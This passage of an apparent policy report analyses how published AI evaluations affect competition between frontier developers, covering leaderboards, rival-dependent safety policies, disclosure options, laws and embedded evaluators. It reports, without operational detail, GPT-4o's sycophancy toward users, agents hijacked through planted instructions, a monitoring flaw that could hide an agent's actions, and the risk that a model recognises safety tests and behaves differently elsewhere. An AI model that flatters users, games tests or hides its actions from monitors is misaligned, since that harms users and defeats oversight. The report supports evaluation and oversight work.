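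On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model trained to refuse fewer questions about security. It also opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which checks users' identities, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The Next Web calls this a direct response to Anthropic.

In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI says it expanded the programme to prepare for more capable models of its own in the following months. The programme had begun in February, two months before Anthropic publicly announced Mythos Preview. The announcement may well have affected the date and scale of the expansion, but it can't explain why OpenAI started the programme.

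GPT-5.5 followed in late April. On 7 May, OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber available to a limited group of people who protect critical infrastructure, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). A source told Axios that the model was roughly as capable as Mythos. OpenAI had almost certainly done most of the work on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber before Anthropic's announcement.

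Within a month, OpenAI could change who got access and what the model would refuse to do. Its choices on both give some support to the fear that competition loosens precautions. OpenAI offered a more permissive model to far more people than Anthropic did, which The Next Web interprets as a bet on broad access against Anthropic's tight restrictions. The argument for broader access is that hospitals, local governments and small security firms also need good defensive tools, and Anthropic's partners were mostly very large companies.

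OpenAI kept some safeguards, however. It vetted users, and those in the highest tier might have to let the company keep records of what they did with the model. Even approved users of GPT-5.5-Cyber couldn't use it to steal credentials or write malware. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) acknowledges that envy of Anthropic could explain the move, but describes the two launches as a more secure way of releasing risky models. Both companies kept their most permissive cyber models away from the general public. Whether OpenAI's approach made misuse more likely depends on how well it vetted users, which can't be determined from the launch announcements.

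If the announcement also led rivals to redirect their research, the results of that research would have come out months later, combined with everything else the rivals had learned by then.

### Tuning a model to a leaderboard

A company can sometimes raise its rank without building a better model. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI trained GPT-4o heavily on data about which of two answers ChatGPT users preferred. Early versions showed little improvement on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning. But an anonymous version did far better than expected on LMArena, and in May 2024 the model took first place there with a record score.

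Some OpenAI staff had warned that relying too much on user preferences could make the model unsafe. People often prefer answers that flatter them. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI declared a "code orange" over the model's sycophancy, or tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear. Some users had become delusional or manic during long conversations with the model, and families later sued. OpenAI and others say it isn't settled how far the chatbot caused these problems. The company says it has since adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

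Of the cases here, this comes closest to a published score rewarding a company for making a model less safe. But the same training also greatly increased ChatGPT's daily users, which staff could track on internal dashboards, and that growth would have been a strong reason to continue even without LMArena.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LMArena let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would be about two standard deviations too high. The paper also found that a few large companies received much more of the voting data than everyone else, and that training on such data could improve a model's performance on prompts like the leaderboard's by up to 112% in relative terms.

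Meta's high-ranking version of Llama 4 also differed from the downloadable version, which ranked much lower once LMArena tested it. LMArena then promised to update its rules, though it disputed parts of the paper's analysis. The new rules didn't remove the incentive to rank highly. Altman made first place a goal for OpenAI in his memo, more than seven months after the paper was published.

Tuning a model to win leaderboard votes is mostly marketing. It takes staff time and may mislead rivals about how far ahead a company is, but it doesn't advance dangerous capabilities. It can still make a model less safe, as it did with GPT-4o, because the flattery that won votes also reached hundreds of millions of users. That harm differed in kind from the disaster described in the race models, and a leaderboard for hacking or biology would create different incentives.

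### Comparisons between countries

Governments publish comparisons too. At the end of September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. Software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

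Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof that American AI was far ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a leader that learns it is far ahead becomes more careful. Lutnick instead used the lead to promote American products, and didn't suggest that it gave American companies time for more precautions.

That attitude predates the evaluation. The White House had called its AI plan "Winning the Race" two months earlier, and the plan had asked for assessments of Chinese models, so the evaluation supplied figures for an existing policy. British ministers used the UK institute's results for Mythos Preview, an American model, to ask businesses to improve their security. How a government uses a result therefore seems to depend a good deal on what it already wants to do.

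### Safety policies that depend on rivals

A published score can affect safety most directly through a company's own rules. Several developers have written policies that make their precautions depend on what competitors do.

Under version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. It would also have to acknowledge how high that risk was and make the case for regulation to the US government.

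Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went further by dropping Anthropic's commitment to pause when safety measures fell behind capabilities. Qi quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that holding back "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors continued. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

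Suppose Anthropic thinks it is four months ahead, and its next model needs a safeguard that will take three months to build. It can pause and still be ahead. If a rival then publishes results that put it only one month behind, Anthropic's lead is no longer significant and its policy no longer calls for a pause, although the model is just as dangerous as before. If the results instead showed the rival to be eight months behind, Anthropic would find it harder to justify going ahead without the safeguard.

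This is close to the equilibrium in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader takes full precautions only if its lead is large enough. In Epoch AI's data for June 2026, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 0.3 points apart, so neither company could easily claim a significant lead based on those scores.

Keeping results secret might not make the clause safer. Without published results, Anthropic would have to estimate its lead from rumours and rivals' released models, and it could wrongly conclude that a competitor had caught up and relax its precautions. Outsiders would also have no way to check whether the competitor had caught up.

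The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

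A high score for a rival's model doesn't meet this condition by itself, because the clause also requires that the model be released and have weak safeguards. An internal model wouldn't count, and presumably neither would one offered only to a few vetted organisations. But an evaluator that published a rival's dangerous abilities without reporting on its safeguards would supply half of the argument for relaxing the rules. Testing both the abilities and the safeguards, and publishing both results, would make the clause harder to misuse, as long as the safeguards were good.

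Under these clauses, a score could affect what a developer does, but they aren't evidence that this has happened. Kaplan said the commitment to pause was dropped because competitors were advancing in general, which anyone could see from their products. A company under enough pressure can also rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did, without waiting for a rival's result to trigger a clause.

### Racing without a scoreboard

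Developers may have enough reasons to race even if nobody publishes a score. Qi's preliminary paper, which hasn't been peer reviewed, models two firms choosing when to release their AI systems. The systems become better and safer with time, but improve more slowly as they approach a maximum quality. The first firm to release gets more than half of the market.

The paper's example formulas give release times for a model that reaches 63% of its maximum quality after one year, if firms discount future profits at 10% a year. A firm without competitors would release the model after about 29 months, at 91% of maximum quality. With two firms, if the first to release gets 60% of the market, the first release comes after less than nine months, at 51% of maximum quality. If the first to release gets only 55% of the market, the first release comes after about 13 months.

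In Qi's model, both firms know exactly how good the other's product is, so the model can't show what effect publication has. But the firms rush because being first is valuable, and a firm that expects a competitor to release soon has that reason to hurry whether or not it has seen the competitor's scores. The reported change to GPT-5.2's launch date fits this explanation at least as well as one based on leaderboards. Qi also finds that voluntary commitments to wait can hold if competitors can observe them and detect violations, which is an argument for more visibility.

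Resources and the number of competitors may matter even more. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed and the result is more dangerous. The paper also finds that above a critical market size, firms race to build the technology even though its expected value to them is negative.

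OpenAI's finances suggest why such pressures are hard to escape. The Journal puts OpenAI's commitments for data centres and chips at up to $1.4 trillion and reports that the company might be unable to pay for them if it kept losing ground. It would have needed ChatGPT to grow whether or not LMArena published its rankings. Google's growth continued after the code red. In February 2026, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credited the launch of Gemini 3 with helping to attract users, according to Fortune (2026).

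Money and scores overlap as explanations because scores help determine where money goes. If a company's rank influences customers and investors, hiding the rank would weaken one source of pressure and leave the rest. Nobody has measured how large that source is. It is probably not the largest, judging by OpenAI's code red, which came when the company had lost corporate customers and web traffic and faced competition from a new Google product.

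### Companies that held back

Visible competition does not always make developers less careful. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a small group, even though the model beat its competitors' in a field with many paying customers. This fits the theory that a company with a clear lead is freer to take precautions. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, when the two companies were close together on public indexes. That is harder to explain, though the attack on Hugging Face had given OpenAI a pressing reason to pause.

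There is also an argument that competition improves safety. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, points out that developers now have automated tests of how their models behave. One is Petri, in which an AI system tries to elicit deception, sabotage and similar behaviour from a model in realistic conversations, and a second system scores the result. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, calls this the first "alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning that researchers can try a change, see whether the score improves, and try again. Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as models became more capable.

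Rinehart thinks the pressure to release new models has created strong incentives to build such tools. A model that deceives its users or sabotages their work is a bad product, so a company has a commercial reason to fix it. The trend he cites is encouraging, but it doesn't show that competition was responsible. He makes an exception for xAI, which faces the same competitors. He warns that the trend may not continue as capabilities grow.

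A company can use an alignment score internally, as Leike describes, so this argument doesn't depend on publication. Publishing the score would add pressure from customers who want to compare suppliers, but it would also give companies a reason to tune their models to the test. A model that had learned to recognise Petri's conversations could score very well and behave differently elsewhere, and the published ranking would then reward the wrong company.

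## Disclosing less, later or to fewer people

An evaluator that has tested a model can limit what it discloses by reporting to a government in confidence, waiting some months, announcing a verdict without the numbers, or combining several companies' results so that nobody can tell whose they are. Rivals then learn less about how close they are to each other, or about whether the others have slowed down. No paper cited so far compares these options, so most claims about their effects have to be inferred from the race models.

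### Telling only a government

By September 2025, CAISI had been testing OpenAI's models for dangerous capabilities for more than a year under a voluntary agreement. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's testers used this access in July to find two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. By combining the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, the testers could take over the computer it was using in about half of their attempts. OpenAI described the work publicly two months later.

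The US government has since widened this kind of access. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

A confidential report leaves rivals with private information, which makes some races safer and others more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Officials who hold two companies' results might try to do better by reassuring the leader when its lead is large and saying nothing when the race is close. But companies that knew about this policy would take silence as a sign of a close race.

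Confidential results can also leak, and a leak to one rival can be worse than publication. Suppose e = 1 and μ = 2, and two developers have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0. Under secrecy, the stronger one sets its safety level at 0.7 and wins, with a 30% risk of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the stronger one lowers its safety level to 0.4, the gap between them, and the risk is 60%. If only the weaker developer learns its rival's capability, the stronger one stays at 0.7, and the weaker one can win by cutting its own safety level to just below 0.3, at a risk of just over 70%. This last case is an extension of the model and does not appear in the original paper.

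Companies' own staff can also leak results, so reporting to officials adds to an existing risk. Officials can limit the added risk by asking only for a verdict and the evidence behind it.

Officials may also use what they learn for other purposes. A government that promotes its own AI industry, as the United States did with its DeepSeek results, could reveal only the findings that suit it. Legal limits on sharing would help, but outsiders would struggle to check whether officials had obeyed them.

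Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that smaller AI labs outside the arrangement were unhappy about the government's secrecy. Large developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had just met officials at the White House to discuss the regulation of frontier models. A government could answer this objection by publishing its rules while keeping each company's results confidential.

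### Publishing late

Delaying publication can give a developer time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it, as with ChatGPT Agent, but it is less useful for calming a race. If two companies advance at the same speed, results published six months late still show that they are level. But if one of them stops today, its rival will keep reading about its earlier work for another six months.

Delaying publication can therefore leave developers with the information that leads them to take risks in Armstrong and colleagues' model, while withholding the information that Fudenberg and Koh think rivals need to hold back together. This inference combines two separate theoretical models and applies mainly to unreleased AI systems, since rivals can test released ones.

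### Announcing only that a model has crossed a threshold

When OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, defenders and officials could act on the label without knowing the model's scores. A label seems to give rivals very little information, since two companies with the same label could have nearly equal or very different capabilities. But in the 2013 model, even that little information can be dangerous.

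Take two developers with e = 1 and μ = 2, each of which knows its own capability. An evaluator announces only whether each is above or below 1. If both are above, neither has any chance of facing a weak rival, and a developer with capability x lowers its safety level from x/2 to (x − 1)/2. Armstrong and colleagues don't analyse labels, but extending their method gives these risks of disaster:

| Where the two developers stand | How often | Nothing published | Label only | Exact capabilities |
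|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both below the threshold | 25% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Both above the threshold | 25% | 17% | 67% | 67% |
| One above, one below | 50% | 25% | about 33% | 17% |
| All races | 100% | 33% | about 50% | 42% |

The label is worse here than either secrecy or full publication. When both developers are above the threshold, it alarms them as much as exact scores would. When only one is above it, the weaker developer knows it is behind and gives up nearly all its precautions for a chance of winning. The stronger one can't see how far behind its rival is, so it is less reassured than it would be by an exact score.

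The result depends on where the threshold is. If it were at 0.2, nearly every developer would be above it, and two developers above it would each lower their safety level by only 0.1. Real thresholds are also set for particular dangers, so two companies whose models are both "Critical" in cybersecurity might be far apart in their ability to automate AI research, which may matter more for winning the race.

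It is also hard to tell from a label whether a developer is holding back. Once a model has passed the highest threshold on a company's scale, its successors can be much more capable and still get the same label. Labels are better suited to agreements like the one Alaga and Schuett propose, in which a model crossing a threshold is itself the signal for developers to pause.

### Pooling the results

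An evaluator can report on several companies without comparing them, as METR did with four companies in its Frontier Risk Report. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with information on how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report on the industry. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

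A report that gives only summary figures can still reveal how companies compare, depending on which figures it gives. If an evaluator published the average score of two companies, each could use its own score to work out the other's. With four companies, each could work out only the average of the other three. If the evaluator published the best score, every company below it would learn how far it was behind the leader, but the leader would not learn how close the runner-up was.

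METR designed the exercise to run periodically, so it doesn't depend on a company releasing a model. Regular reports could show whether the field as a whole was slowing down. They would be much less useful for detecting a company that broke an agreement. If one of four companies doubled its speed, the average would rise by only 25%, and the others couldn't tell which company had caused the increase.

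The companies' cooperation also affected what the public learned. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

### Publishing conduct instead of scores

An evaluator can also report how carefully a company behaves and leave out how capable its models are. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the findings. Among other things, OpenAI tested for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. The companies' customers learned something about how the models behaved without either company revealing an unreleased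 model.

Reviews of a company's safety arguments can also cover internal use. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6 and published its opinion. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that the model and its less capable predecessors posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the claim. Readers could see that an outsider with access to private material was unconvinced, and rivals got no score to compare with their own.

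However, a developer's conduct can reveal something about its capability. In the 2013 model, when each developer knows only its own capability, more capable developers choose more safety. With two developers and e = 1, someone who saw a safety level of 0.6 could infer a capability of 1.2. Real safeguards can also reveal capability, since unusually strict security suggests that a company has something unusually dangerous to protect.

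Information about safety work may also have little effect on speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* normally assumes that companies spend 5% of their computing power on safety. If every company had to spend 25%, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to 54%. If the companies also followed a common rule on capability research, the chance would be 4%. An evaluator that wanted to help companies slow down together would therefore have to report on their capability research as well as their safeguards.

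### What the laws make public

The EU AI Act relies mostly on confidential reports. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, but they give technical documentation to regulators on request. Developers of the most advanced models must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents to the authorities, who must protect trade secrets.

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, including the results of its risk assessment. They publish a summary only where needed to assess or reduce the risk, and may remove sensitive material from it. The AI Office can therefore compare developers in far more detail than the developers themselves can.

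California's SB 53 makes more of this public. Large developers may redact their published risk summaries to protect trade secrets and security, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They also send confidential reports on internal use of their models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

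The law also includes a form of pooling. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual report on critical safety incidents that doesn't identify the companies involved. After considering the effect on trade secrets and security, it can also pass individual incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, so a company that reports in confidence can't assume that only one office will read its report.

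New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new state office is to assess the developers and issue annual reports.

Federal law could override these state rules. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises a White House proposal to do so, which was not yet law in July.

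### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will use controls to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside evaluator to check them too, and have a committee of independent board members oversee the results.

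None of the four commitments requires a company to publish anything. The teams and evaluators report to the board committee, so a company could keep its promises without the public, or even the government, seeing a result. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method. Without either, two companies' evaluations may be hard to compare even if both companies publish them.

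The accord also leaves each company free to develop as fast as it likes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies its race model to the accord and concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Audits could still reduce the risk by improving safety work. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, and they could use those meetings to decide what evaluators should tell rivals about internal models, though the accord doesn't require this.

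### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company, where they can examine unreleased models and talk to staff. In September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit them. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

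On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources. The companies feared that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. The safeguards under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and wasn't seeking approval over whole reports. More than 200 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for evaluators to control their findings and be protected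 from retaliation.

OpenAI had already tried a version of the idea. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, in October. The evaluators couldn't themselves disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes.

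### What came of the pledges

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other major business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would pay their own costs.

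On 16 November, OpenAI announced four pilots in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest one for which details are available, in which six people will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine attempts to control them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The other two pilots involve smaller research groups. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Goodfire will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training.

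Apollo will publish two reports under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers will therefore know more about what is missing than they did after the summer review.

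Critics say the pilots fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but agrees OpenAI hasn't met Altman's commitment.

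Staff may also hesitate to speak to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

### What embedded evaluators could tell rivals

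Embedded evaluators could also shorten the monitoring lag, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. They could announce that a company had stopped a large training run, or was keeping to an agreed speed, without revealing a score or method. Rivals would learn what they needed to know about the company's conduct, but very little about how close its capabilities were to their own.

OpenAI's four pilots concern the behaviour of its models and the quality of its safeguards, so a rival could read every report and still not know whether OpenAI was speeding up. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed comes closer to showing this, but it covered only one company. For an agreement on pacing, each company would need a similar report on the others, using the same measure.

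Barring evaluators from working at two companies at once would make leaks less likely, but it would also make the companies harder to compare. Separate teams could still reach comparable verdicts if they followed a common standard. Rivals would also have to believe an evaluator that the company under assessment had chosen and perhaps paid. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators depend on companies for access. A company that wanted rivals to trust a report that it had slowed down would have good reason to give its evaluator more independence.

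### Rivals abroad

A law or agreement in one country doesn't reveal what companies elsewhere are building. If American developers held back because they could verify one another's restraint, a Chinese developer could continue without their knowledge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that when only one company follows the common rule, its rivals slow down only partly. A rule that binds one country's companies would probably face the same problem on a larger scale.

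National rules could still help while foreign rivals remain well behind. American models lead Chinese ones by an average of seven months, which gives American companies some room to slow down if they can trust one another. They would need up-to-date information about Chinese models to know how much room they had left.

Rivals may not need to see everything. *The IAEA Solution* finds that an agreement to share some discoveries in return for restraint can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.
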